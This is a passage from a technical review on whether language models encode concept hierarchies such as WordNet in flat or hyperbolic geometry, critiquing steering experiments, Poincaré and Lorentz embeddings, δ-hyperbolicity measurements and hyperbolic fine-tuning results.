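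The interventions come closer to meeting the functional view's requirement of clean steering, but they only compare the probabilities of two parent categories. Sakata and colleagues steered the model to treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but didn't check whether it still treated him as an athlete, which clean steering would also require.

### How much the prompt matters

The interventions worked less well on Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models. They succeeded for 53% of locations, 28% of persons and only 12% of organisms, although accuracy was similar to that of the other models. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that influence this model's predictions may not be linear.

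Their appendix points to a simpler explanation, that much of the weakness comes from the multiple-choice prompts used in the main experiments. When they used plain sentences of the form "X is a Y" instead, intervention success in Qwen3 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.78 for persons and from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms.

The change of prompt also narrowed the gap between the map and the simpler methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, intervention success for persons rose from 0.10 to 0.70 with the plain average and from 0.64 to 0.92 with the map. In Qwen3 14B, the plain average did better than the map for locations (0.79 against 0.71) and organisms (0.54 against 0.47). The map was still more accurate in every domain.

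### Reading a parent and changing it

For organisations, the directions in Llama 3.1 8B identified the right parent 93% of the time, but intervening on them changed the parent only 57% of the time. The gap was wider when Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain and used it in another. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but intervention success dropped sharply, and for some pairs the interventions almost never worked. The maps' directions also overlapped less between domains than within them. The researchers conclude that the model encodes each hierarchy in its own subspace.

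Part of the gap may come from using the same vector to read and to change the parent. If we ignore b, the vector $W^{\dagger}o$ is the one to add to the child's state in order to produce o. To read the parent off, we would compare o with Ws, and

$$o\cdot(Ws) = (W^{\top}o)\cdot s$$

so the reading vector is $W^{\top}o$. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and o is (1, 1). The vector to add is (0.5, 2), the reading vector is (2, 0.5), and the cosine between them is only 0.47. The unembedding and hidden-state directions for sex differed in a similar way before whitening. Without an agreed inner product for the intermediate layers, there is no reason to expect one vector to do both jobs well.

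Sakata and colleagues also varied how many directions of the map they kept. The scores peaked at about 150 to 250 dimensions, or 4% to 5% of each model's hidden state, which they take as evidence that hierarchical information occupies a small subspace. But the inverse map amplifies weak directions: if W shrinks a direction by a factor of 100, the inverse stretches it by the same factor, along with any error in the estimate. With only eight training examples per map, discarding weak directions could improve the scores even if they carried some information about the hierarchy.

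### Do all hierarchies have the same shape?

To compare the shapes of different hierarchies, Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology, a method that grows a ball around every point and records the radii at which the balls merge or form loops. They then measured how far apart these records were. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text, which came from programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and a general English corpus. They conclude that hierarchies in different domains have broadly similar shapes.

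The comparison uses unit-length concept directions that have passed through the inverse map for the hierarchies, but raw hidden states for ordinary text. These differences in length or processing could account for much of the larger distance. The hierarchies could also look alike because their vectors are nearly orthogonal. Orthogonal unit vectors are all 1.41 apart, so the balls around them all merge at the same radius, whatever the vectors represent. A fairer baseline would put random groupings of the same entities through the same maps.

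In two-dimensional plots, the concept directions clustered by subtree, such as Africa or Asia, and separated by depth within a cluster. The clusters are consistent with a shared parent component. The separation by depth is harder to interpret because directions at different depths come from different maps.

### Right angles at every layer

Shang and colleagues measured the angle that should be 90 degrees under the orthogonality claim. They tested 25 vision models and 19 language models, using categories from the image collection ImageNet-22K as concepts and WordNet to identify parents and siblings. They reduced the hidden states to a common number of dimensions (500 in most experiments), whitened them, and averaged them over each concept's members to get its vector.

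The first column of numbers gives their averages over layers and WordNet pairs. The second gives the averages with a random unrelated concept in place of the parent. The third gives the calculated values for a parent that is the average of four unrelated children with vectors of equal length.

| Cosine between | Actual parent | Random concept as parent | Average of four unrelated children |
|---|---|---|---|
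| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Child–parent difference and parent | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| Child–parent differences of two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 | −0.33 |

The first two values for the actual parent determine the relative lengths of the vectors. When the child–parent difference is orthogonal to the parent's vector, the cosine between parent and child equals the parent's length divided by the child's, so the parent's vector is 0.72 times as long as the child's in a typical pair. By Pythagoras' theorem, the difference is √(1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.69 times as long as the child's vector, so it is about as long as the parent's vector.

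The third value then gives the similarity between siblings. For two sibling vectors of length one, the parent component contributes 0.52 to the dot product and the two differences contribute −0.30 × 0.48 ≈ −0.14, so the cosine is about 0.37. This matches the positive similarity that Shang and colleagues found between siblings and, as in Gemma-2B, fits the approximate version of the functional view.

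The right angle may come from the averaging. If the average for "mammal" includes the members of its child categories, the mean-vector identity makes the dot products between the parent and the child–parent differences average to zero for any data. Those differences must then also point away from each other. The last column shows that four unrelated children would give both results. Only the parent–child cosine indicates that siblings resemble each other, because it is 0.72, well above the 0.50 that unrelated children would give.

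Shang and colleagues don't specify whether a parent's average includes its children's members. If "mammal" instead has a separate set of members, the identity doesn't apply and the right angle is much stronger evidence. Their control with a random concept doesn't show which is the case because it removes both the nesting and the meaning, as do the random parents that Park and colleagues tried. Reassigning members to categories at random while keeping the hierarchy would separate the effect of nesting from that of meaning.

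The result holds at every layer, but this doesn't help much, since an effect of averaging would also appear at every layer. The spread of the cosines is more useful because the identity constrains only their average. In the four models for which the paper shows individual pairs, including Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, the cosines were symmetric around zero, and the vision models' values were slightly more concentrated. Comparing the spread with that of a shuffled hierarchy would show how much of the pattern depends on meaning.

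Shang and colleagues' main result is that, after a single rotation to align two models, the difference between two concepts, such as dog and cat, points in similar directions in both. The average cosine was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of vision models and 0.49 for a language model and a vision model. They connect this to the hierarchy by proposing that models share the components that distinguish child concepts from their parents. But they drew the pairs of concepts at random, and most random pairs are as unrelated as a dog and a sofa, so the result shows that the models share a broad layout of concepts. A separate average for parent–child pairs would test the proposal more directly.

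### Recovering WordNet distances

Other researchers have asked whether they can read the tree itself from the hidden states. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work that recovered distances in the WordNet graph by applying linear transformations to a language model's activations.

This is what we would expect if each step down the tree added a perpendicular component of the same length, because the squared distance between two concepts would then be proportional to the number of steps between them. However, a linear probe can stretch and tilt the space before it measures distances, so its success doesn't show that the components were perpendicular in the original space. A probe can also fit a meaningless tree, because if there are fewer words than dimensions and their vectors are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to any positions we choose. We can tell that the probe has found something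 in the model only by testing it on words left out of its training.

An earlier test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows how much this matters. As *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) recounts, researchers trained a small neural network to recognise whether one word is a hypernym of another and tested it on 576 pairs. It was over 90% accurate when the more general word was new to it but the specific word was not. When both were new, its accuracy fell below 60%, close to chance. By this standard, the split that Sakata and colleagues used is a strict one, because it keeps whole subtrees out of the maps' training examples. (Limisiewicz and Mareček also probed BERT for depth and distance in WordNet in 2021, with a rotation followed by a scaling of the axes, and other probes measure distance in hyperbolic space.)

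### Concepts that move with the context

All of these methods average over members or examples to get one vector for each concept. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, by Hu and colleagues, suggests that this averaging loses information. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and then into prompts that emphasised one aspect, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of" followed by the word, and measured how each word's hidden state moved. In 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the words moved in different directions, and the main direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance.

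A prompt moves each word's vector differently, so the child–parent difference (for example, the vector for "dog" minus the one for "mammal") can change with the prompt, and so can its angle to the parent's vector. If every word moved by the same vector, the shift would cancel out in the subtraction and the difference would be the same in every context.

The movement was partly predictable. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, with rank correlations between about −0.2 and −0.4. General terms such as "organism" are less concrete than specific ones such as "dog", so parent concepts may shift less predictably than their children. Hu and colleagues chose their words for concreteness and density of neighbours, not for their place in a hierarchy, so their data don't test this. Applying the same six prompts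 to parent–child pairs would show whether a right angle measured in one context also holds in another.

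## The hyperbolic view: trees fit negatively curved space

The accounts so far all place concepts in flat space, but some researchers put hierarchies in hyperbolic space because a tree soon runs out of room in a flat space with few dimensions. The number of nodes in a binary tree doubles at every level, so a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. Suppose we draw it on a flat sheet with the root in the middle and each level on a circle 0.693 units further out than the last. The leaves lie on a circle of radius 6.93 and circumference about 43.5, so each leaf gets about 0.04 units of the circle, while each of the two nodes at the first level gets about 2.2.

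In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2π sinh r, which grows like πeʳ for large r. At radius 6.93 the circumference is about 3,217 units, so each leaf gets about 3.1 units. Another level would double both the number of leaves and the circumference, so the leaves never become crowded.

Curvature describes how a circle's circumference depends on its radius. On a flat sheet, the circumference is 2π times the radius. On a globe, it grows more slowly. The equator, for example, is only four times as long as its radius measured along the surface from the pole. On a negatively curved surface, such as the frilled edge of a lettuce leaf, the circumference grows faster than on a flat sheet. Hyperbolic space has the same negative curvature everywhere. Flat space can also hold a tree, but it needs more dimensions, because the surface of a ball in d dimensions grows only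 as the (d − 1)th power of its radius.

### Distance in the Poincaré ball

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, turned this argument into a method for learning vectors. They use the Poincaré ball, a map that squeezes all of hyperbolic space into a ball of radius one. The distance between two points u and v on the map is

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

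Near the edge of the ball, the denominator approaches zero and distances grow without limit, so the edge itself is infinitely far away.

The points u = (0.9, 0) and v = (0, 0.9) have a squared distance of 1.62 on the map, and each factor in the denominator is 0.19, so d = arcosh(1 + 3.24/0.0361) = arcosh(90.75) ≈ 5.20. Each point is 2.94 from the centre, so a detour through the centre would be 5.89 long, and the direct route saves only 0.69. If we move both points out to radius 0.99 on the map, the direct route is 9.89 long and the detour 10.59. The saving is still 0.69, although the distances have nearly doubled.

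Hyperbolic space suits trees because its distances behave like distances in a tree. In a tree, the only path between two siblings runs through their parent. In the hyperbolic plane, the shortest path between two points far from the centre, in different directions, is nearly as long as the path through the centre. In flat space, if two points are equally far from the centre and at a right angle, the direct path is about 71% as long as the path through the centre, however far out they are.

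### Learning a position for every noun

Nickel and Kiela's training data were the 82,115 noun synsets in WordNet and all 743,241 "is a" pairs among them, including indirect ones such as dog and animal. They started each noun at a random point very close to the centre and adjusted the positions to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(u,v)} \log\frac{e^{-d(u,v)}}{\sum_{v'} e^{-d(u,v')}}$$

The published formula leaves out the minus sign. The sum in the denominator runs over v and ten randomly chosen nouns unrelated to u. If "dog" is 1 unit from "mammal" and 3 units from each of the ten others, the fraction is 0.42. Moving those ten to 5 units away raises the fraction to 0.85 and cuts this pair's loss from 0.86 to 0.17. Minimizing the loss therefore pulls related nouns together and pushes unrelated ones apart.

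Ordinary gradient descent measures its steps in Euclidean distance, but a small Euclidean step near the edge of the ball covers a large hyperbolic distance. Nickel and Kiela correct for this with the Riemannian gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient at a point θ by (1 − ‖θ‖²)²/4. This factor is 0.25 at the centre, 0.009 at a radius of 0.9 and 0.0001 at 0.99. If a step still moves a point out of the ball, the method puts it back just inside the edge. Nickel and Kiela also used a tenth of the normal learning rate for the first ten passes through the data, so that training could find good directions for the nouns before moving them outwards.

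The loss doesn't indicate which noun in a pair is more general, because the distance is the same in both directions. General nouns still settle near the centre, which is the best place for a noun paired with others in every direction. "Entity", the root of the hierarchy, is paired with every other noun, while a noun at the bottom is paired only with its own ancestors. If the bottom nouns lie in all directions at a radius of 0.9, a point at the centre is 2.94 from each of them, whereas a point at radius 0.9 is close to a few but up to 5.89 from the rest.

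The distance from the centre can then indicate which of two related nouns is the parent. Nickel and Kiela tested this on 2,163 noun pairs from HyperLex, where people had rated how far one thing is a type of another. The scores from five-dimensional Poincaré vectors had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.39 for Euclidean vectors.

### A Euclidean baseline inside the unit ball

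The main results come from a reconstruction test. For each noun, the researchers ranked the other nouns by distance and checked whether its relatives came before unrelated nouns. Mean average precision (MAP) summarises these rankings and is 100% when all relatives come before all unrelated nouns. The table shows the MAP in per cent that Nickel and Kiela reported, followed by the MAP from a later replication with their own code.

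| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 2017 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Poincaré, 2017 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Euclidean, replication | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Poincaré, replication | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

*Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (Bansal and Benton, 2021) replicated the comparison. It confirmed the large advantage of hyperbolic space up to 20 dimensions, but found that the advantage disappears at 50. At 50 dimensions, the Euclidean vectors had a better mean rank than the hyperbolic ones (1.8 against 4.9, where 1 is perfect).

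Nickel and Kiela explained on GitHub that a regularisation method had lowered the scores of their Euclidean vectors. Bansal and Benton suspect that the original code forced these vectors into a ball of radius one, a limit that only Poincaré vectors need. When they imposed this limit, the scores fell to about the level reported in 2017. Raising the limit from 1 to 5 lifted MAP in 100 dimensions from 11.2% to 92.3%. The fivefold advantage at 200 dimensions therefore came from a weakened Euclidean baseline. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the replicated comparison gives no reason to expect the model to need hyperbolic space for WordNet.

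Reconstruction only tests whether the vectors can store relations they were trained on. Nickel and Kiela also tested held-out relations and found a MAP of about 86% for Poincaré vectors in 50 dimensions and 29% for Euclidean ones, but Bansal and Benton did not repeat this test. More recent results on held-out relations vary. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) reports that 16-dimensional hyperbolic vectors beat Euclidean vectors of the same size under standard training, but had trouble representing both short and long distances in WordNet. *Intrinsic Associative Memory on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) embedded the nouns in ten hyperbolic dimensions and obtained a mean rank of 477 on held-out relations, compared with 4.3 in Nickel and Kiela's 2017 paper. These two tests held out different relations, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the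 setup.

### The Lorentz model

The fraction in the Poincaré distance causes numerical trouble near the edge, where it divides by numbers close to zero. Nickel and Kiela (2018), in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, avoided it with another map of the same space. The Lorentz model adds one coordinate, x₀, and places the points on a bowl-shaped surface. The distance is

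$$d(x,y) = \operatorname{arcosh}\big(x_0y_0 - x_1y_1 - \dots - x_ny_n\big)$$

The earlier points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) become (9.53, 9.47, 0) and (9.53, 0, 9.47) on this surface. Only the first coordinates contribute to their distance, which is arcosh(9.53²) ≈ 5.20, as before. There is also a simple formula for moving along the surface's shortest path in any direction, so training can take exact steps instead of approximate ones.

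Using the Lorentz model instead of the Poincaré model raised MAP on the WordNet nouns from 11.8% to 30.5% in two dimensions and from 86.5% to 92.8% in ten. Since both models describe the same space, the gain comes from easier optimisation. When Bansal and Benton replicated the comparison and tuned the learning rate for each model, the two were almost equal in ten dimensions (88.7% for Poincaré and 88.6% for Lorentz).

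The 2018 paper also inferred a hierarchy from similarity scores alone, using the number of related words that 103 Indo-European languages share. The method recovered groups such as Romance and Germanic, and placed Latin nearer the centre than Italian. These positions suggest an ancestry, provided that older languages resemble more of the others.

### Cones for "is a"

Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, objected that a symmetric distance is a poor way to represent a relation with a direction. They gave each concept x a cone that starts at x and opens away from the centre, and counted y as a kind of x if y lies inside. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is

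$$\psi(x) = \arcsin\left(K\,\frac{1-\|x\|^2}{\|x\|}\right)$$

With K = 0.1, this angle is 82 degrees at a radius of 0.1, 8.6 degrees at 0.5 and 1.2 degrees at 0.9. The researchers chose the formula so that the cones nest. If mammal lies in the animal cone, the whole mammal cone does too, so anything in the mammal cone is also an animal, as nested word sets require. The formula fails close to the centre, and Ganea and colleagues prove that no cone wider than 90 degrees to each side can nest in this way.

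They trained the model on WordNet's direct links and tested whether it could classify indirect ones. They removed WordNet's root because links to it are trivial to predict. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in per cent for five-dimensional vectors. The columns differ in the share of indirect links also included in the training data.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
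| Euclidean distance | 26.8 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
| Poincaré distance | 29.4 | 70.2 | 83.6 |
| Euclidean cones | 28.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 29.2 | 80.1 | 92.8 |

Perfectly fitted cones would imply every indirect link, so the 29.2% in the first column means the trained cones either missed many direct links or contained many unrelated nouns. With 10% of the indirect links in training, Euclidean and Poincaré distances scored about the same. The gap between them was much larger in the 2017 paper, although the tests and measures differ.

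Ganea and colleagues also found that Euclidean cones matched the hyperbolic ones when they started from trained Poincaré vectors. They note that starting this way has no mathematical justification, since the two spaces measure distance differently. The result suggests that much of the advantage came from a good starting layout rather than from the curvature of the space in which training finished. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents containment without cones, using subspaces of a flat space for concepts. It reports better WordNet reconstruction than ten-dimensional hyperbolic vectors, though it used 64 or 128 dimensions.

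### Fewer dimensions, more digits

Rik Sarkar's construction embeds a tree in the hyperbolic plane without any training. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) extended it. The construction places the root at the centre and spaces its children evenly on a circle around it. To place a child's own children, it shifts the map so that the child is at the centre, spaces them around it away from the root, and shifts the map back. Every edge has the same hyperbolic length. Longer edges make the embedding more accurate, because the direct path between two branches is shorter than the path along the tree by a fixed amount, such as the 0.69 above, which matters less as the distances grow.

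Storing points far from the centre requires high numerical precision. A point at hyperbolic distance d from the centre lies about 2e⁻ᵈ from the edge of the map. At a distance of 40 this gap is 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a 64-bit floating-point number rounds the point's radius to exactly 1, which puts the point infinitely far away. The number of digits needed therefore grows in proportion to the distance, whereas in flat space it grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

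De Sa and colleagues embedded WordNet's nouns in two dimensions with a mean average precision (MAP) of 98.9%, but needed almost 500 bits for each number, or about 1,000 bits per noun. With ten dimensions, 32 bits per number were enough, or 320 bits per noun. Fifty flat dimensions at 32 bits would take 1,600. The required precision grows in proportion to the tree's longest path but only with the logarithm of the largest number of children any node has, so hyperbolic embeddings are most compact for short, bushy trees.

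### A perfect embedding in spacetime

Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Geometry of Meaning* to have embedded all 82,115 WordNet nouns perfectly in three dimensions. They use the spacetime of special relativity, with one time dimension and two space dimensions. In this spacetime, one event can influence another only if light has time to travel between them. The researchers place each concept in the region its parent can influence, so general concepts correspond to causes and specific ones to effects.

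The nouns start at random positions in space, all at time zero. Whenever a child is too early for its parent to reach it, the algorithm moves the child later, repeating this until every parent can reach its children. To find a noun's parent, the algorithm searches the noun's past for the noun with the smallest interval, which is the squared time difference minus the squared distance. Among a noun's true ancestors, the parent always has the smallest interval because the interval grows with each step back along the chain of ancestors.

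However, this procedure can place unrelated nouns in a noun's past, and one of them may be separated from the noun by a smaller interval than its parent is. After the first stage, about 90% of the nouns had the right chain of ancestors. For the rest, the algorithm compares the result with WordNet, moves each misplaced child until its interval from the true parent is about 10⁻⁵, and repeats the check. The process took about eight hours on an ordinary processor.

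The perfect score depends on this repair step and on a simplified WordNet. Only 60,591 of the nouns have a single path to the root, and Anabalón and colleagues kept one path for each of the others. In a separate test on 1,182 mammal nouns, they allowed a child to have two parents. They counted a second parent only if it lay within 10⁻⁶ of the first, and shifted points until this rule gave the right answer.

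A tree in which every noun has one parent can be stored as a list of parents. Identifying one noun among 82,115 takes 17 bits, which easily fit in three coordinates. Without a test on held-out relations, the result shows only that the method can store a known list. It doesn't support the suggestion that all discrete data has a perfect three-dimensional representation. Anabalón and colleagues acknowledge that their WordNet score isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. They also give the best hyperbolic MAP as 6.8, which appears to be the percentage improvement listed in the 2018 Lorentz paper, where the MAP was 92.8%.

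### The Euclidean answer: square the distance

Hyperbolic methods try to make distance match the number of steps between nodes in a tree, which flat space can't do exactly. Suppose a root has three children, each at distance 1 from it and 2 from one another. In flat space, the root must be the midpoint between the first child and the second, and between the first and the third, so the second and third children would have to be the same point. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) cites the known result that the worst-case distortion for a tree with n nodes grows like √(log log n). This expression rises very slowly, from about 1.4 for a thousand nodes to 1.6 for a million.

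The problem disappears if we use the square of the distance. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, set out the construction to explain a finding by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning. After a linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors in BERT roughly matched the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The construction puts the root at the origin and gives each edge its own direction, at a right angle to all the others. Each node's position is its parent's position plus one unit along the new direction. For a tree with four edges:

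| Concept | Position | Squared distance from dog | Steps from dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| mammal | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| bird | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| robin | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 |

Moving from one node to another takes one unit step for each edge on the path, and all these steps are perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the two nodes equals the number of edges on the path. This works for every tree. BERT follows the pattern loosely, with the average squared length of an edge ranging from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation.

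Hierarchical orthogonality is a weaker version of this construction. By Theorem 8, each step down the tree is perpendicular to the steps above it, but steps in separate branches need not be perpendicular to each other. A model could save dimensions by using one direction for "large" among both mammals and birds, but a large mammal and a large bird would then have a squared distance of 2, although they are four steps apart in the tree. Shang and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.30 between siblings' differences from their parent, which would put siblings at a squared distance of 2.6 instead of the construction's 2, if the steps have length one.

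### One dimension per edge

For a tree with n nodes, the exact construction needs n − 1 dimensions, one for each edge. No other exact arrangement needs fewer, because the distances between nodes determine its shape. The 593 noun synsets that Park and colleagues tested in Gemma-2B would need 592 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Adding their 364 verb synsets would still leave more than half of the dimensions free. All of WordNet's nouns would need 82,114 dimensions, about forty times as many as the model has.

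An approximate version needs far fewer dimensions. Coenen and colleagues point out that the edges can be random vectors, since random directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. If each edge has an average squared length of 1, the squared distance between nodes m steps apart averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d) in d dimensions. The paper gives a different formula for the standard deviation, which doesn't follow from its own setup. In 2,048 dimensions the standard deviation is about 3% of m. If the tree of all 82,115 nouns were embedded this way, every noun's parent and children would almost certainly be closer to it than any other noun, though a path of 20 steps would often be indistinguishable from one of 21.

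Such a tree can be built without an overall plan, by making each child its parent plus a new random vector. So the crowding of 1,024 leaves on a flat sheet is a weak reason to expect hyperbolic geometry in a model with thousands of dimensions. The need to share those dimensions with everything else the model represents constrains the nouns more tightly.

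## Do language models use hyperbolic geometry?

A trained model might use curved geometry to arrange its concepts even though it has enough dimensions not to need it. Park and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "we do not find such a connection in LLMs", but they reported no hyperbolic measurement, so their result means only that flat geometry was enough to describe what they saw. Other researchers have studied curvature directly by testing whether the vectors of ordinary models are already arranged like the nodes of a tree, using hyperbolic probes to read hierarchies out of the vectors, or building or fine-tuning models in hyperbolic space. Success with one of these approaches doesn't imply success with the others.

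### The four-point test

Gromov δ-hyperbolicity measures how far a set of distances departs from those in a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs. The δ of the four points is half the gap between the two largest sums. In a tree, those two sums are always equal, so δ is 0. For example, suppose "dog" and "cat" fall under mammal, "robin" and "owl" under bird, and both categories under animal. Counting steps along the tree, dog–cat plus robin–owl gives 2 + 2 = 4, and the other two pairings each give 4 + 4 = 8.

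For a square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, and δ is 0.41. Researchers usually divide δ by the diameter, the largest distance in the set, and often double the result, which gives 0.586 for the square. By Ptolemy's inequality, this is the highest possible value for four points in flat space of any dimension.

Yang, B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, computed this score for the token embeddings of each prompt in four sets of maths problems. The averages for three LLaMA models and Gemma-7B lay between 0.06 and 0.12. They read the score on a scale from 0 (tree-like) to 1 (flat) and concluded that the embeddings are strongly tree-like. But some arrangements without any curvature score just as low:

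| Points | Distance | 2δ / diameter |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, robin, owl | Steps in the tree | 0 |
| Corners of a square | Straight line | 0.586 |
| Four equally spaced points on a circle | Along the circle | 1 |
| 100 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions | Straight line | about 0.06 |
| Four nodes of a flat tree with orthogonal edges | Straight line | 0.157 |
| Tokens of a maths prompt, LLaMA3-8B | Straight line | 0.06 to 0.08 |

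The figure for random vectors is a rough calculation. If the entries are normally distributed, the distance between two vectors averages 90.5 with a standard deviation of 1. All the vectors are therefore about equally far apart, like leaves attached directly to the root of a tree, and the three sums are nearly equal for any four of them. Among 100 vectors, the widest gap between the two largest sums is around 5 or 6, and the diameter is about 94.

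The four nodes of the flat tree lie on a chain at steps 0, 4, 5 and 9. Their distances are the square roots of the step counts, so the sums are 4, 4 and 4.47. A low score can therefore come from a hyperbolic tree, a flat tree or no tree at all.

Yang and colleagues give reference values for a sphere (0.99) and several kinds of graph, but not for random vectors. They must have measured distances along the sphere's surface to get 0.99, but they measured distances between tokens in straight lines.

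The score also depends on how many points are used and how the results are summarised. The formal definition uses the set of four points that fits a tree worst, and adding points cannot improve that worst case. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.015 and a maximum of 0.12 to 0.16 for the same set of distances, though these are between models rather than words. A single very distant token has the opposite effect, because it increases the diameter and so lowers the score for all the other points.

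Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) mapped δ across the layers of ten open models in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last, which they interpret as a move towards a tree. However, their formula divides δ, rather than 2δ, by the diameter, which gives at most 0.293 for straight-line distances. The published values are higher, so they can't come from that formula, and it is unclear what the layer profile shows. The points are also tokens from a single prompt, so even a perfect tree might reflect grammar or word order instead of the relation between mammal and animal.

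### Vector length and word frequency

In a Poincaré embedding, general nouns lie near the centre. Yang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the lengths of token embeddings. In LLaMA3-8B, the average length was 0.353 for function words such as "to", 0.499 for category nouns such as "animal" and "fruit", and 0.569 for specific words such as "dog" and "apple".

Function words are not parents of "dog", so the test of hierarchy is the comparison between category nouns and specific words. The ranges of their lengths overlap in all four models, and in LLaMA-13B their average lengths are almost the same (1.494 and 1.501). The category nouns were also about three times as frequent as the specific words in the data for LLaMA3-8B. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between frequency and length is only a correlation. Comparing parents and children of equal frequency would separate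 the effect of frequency from that of hierarchy. Even then, longer vectors for children would not be evidence of curvature, because each step down the hierarchy also adds length in the flat theory of Park and colleagues.

Frequency and spelling affect other signs of hierarchy too. Networks that grow in hyperbolic space tend to have a few hubs with very many links. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) linked similar token embeddings in six models and found such hubs, but they were almost all symbols rather than general concepts. In each model, at least 99 of the 100 most connected tokens contained no letter or digit.

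Some researchers have measured the curvature around each token. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) reports significantly negative Ricci curvature, a measure of local shape, in GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B. It also concludes that the tokens lie on several pieces joined together rather than on one smooth surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) supports this with a statistical test, which often rejected the hypothesis that the neighbourhood around a token is smooth. Hyperbolic space is smooth and has the same curvature everywhere, so it is at best a rough description of a token space like this.

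### Hyperbolic probes and retrained encoders

A hyperbolic probe applies a trained map to a model's hidden states, places the results in hyperbolic space and compares the distances there with those in a tree. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) did this with the Poincaré ball and recovered subspaces of BERT that carry hierarchical information. Probes usually place vectors in the ball with the exponential map, which keeps a vector's direction and turns its length into a hyperbolic distance from the centre. The curvature therefore comes from the probe. BERT's own representation space could be flat, since a Euclidean probe that uses squared distances also recovers trees from BERT.

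*Elastic Representations via Hyperbolic Geometry* (2026) compared hyperbolic and flat training on top of a frozen encoder. Hyperbolic training did better on classification and clustering, especially when it compressed the output to 32 dimensions, while flat training was slightly ahead on retrieval. Higher curvature helped a lot at 8 dimensions but made little difference at 3,072. Similarly, flat vectors for the WordNet nouns caught up once they had enough dimensions. Hyperbolic space is therefore useful for short vectors, but these results don't show that the encoder's own vectors lie in a curved space.

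Other work changes the model instead of probing it. *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018) trained Poincaré embeddings on top of text encoders and found gains on some downstream tasks but not all. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024) retrains encoder models with the sum of two losses. A clustering loss pulls the names of related entities together in the Poincaré ball and pushes unrelated ones apart. A centripetal loss places each parent nearer the centre than its children, so the training imposes the order by radius.

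*Hierarchical Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry* (2025) took a similar approach with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and tested it on WordNet and on ontologies of diseases, foods and medical terms. Both the Poincaré and Lorentz versions clearly beat the flat model, before and after the flat model was fine-tuned. This is evidence that retraining for hierarchy helps, but showing that the curvature helps would require a comparison with a flat model trained with equivalent losses.

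### Fine-tuning in hyperbolic space

LoRA, the most widely used method of fine-tuning with limited computing resources, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, B and A, that add a correction BAx to the output Wx. HypLoRA, a version by Yang and colleagues, moves x into hyperbolic space, applies BA there and moves the result back. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classes such methods as hybrids because the underlying model stays frozen and works in flat space. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the same number of trained parameters.

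| Model | Arithmetic: LoRA | HypLoRA | Commonsense: LoRA | HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7 | 44.4 | – | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.0 | 51.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 68.6 | 71.2 | – | – |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9 | 74.2 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
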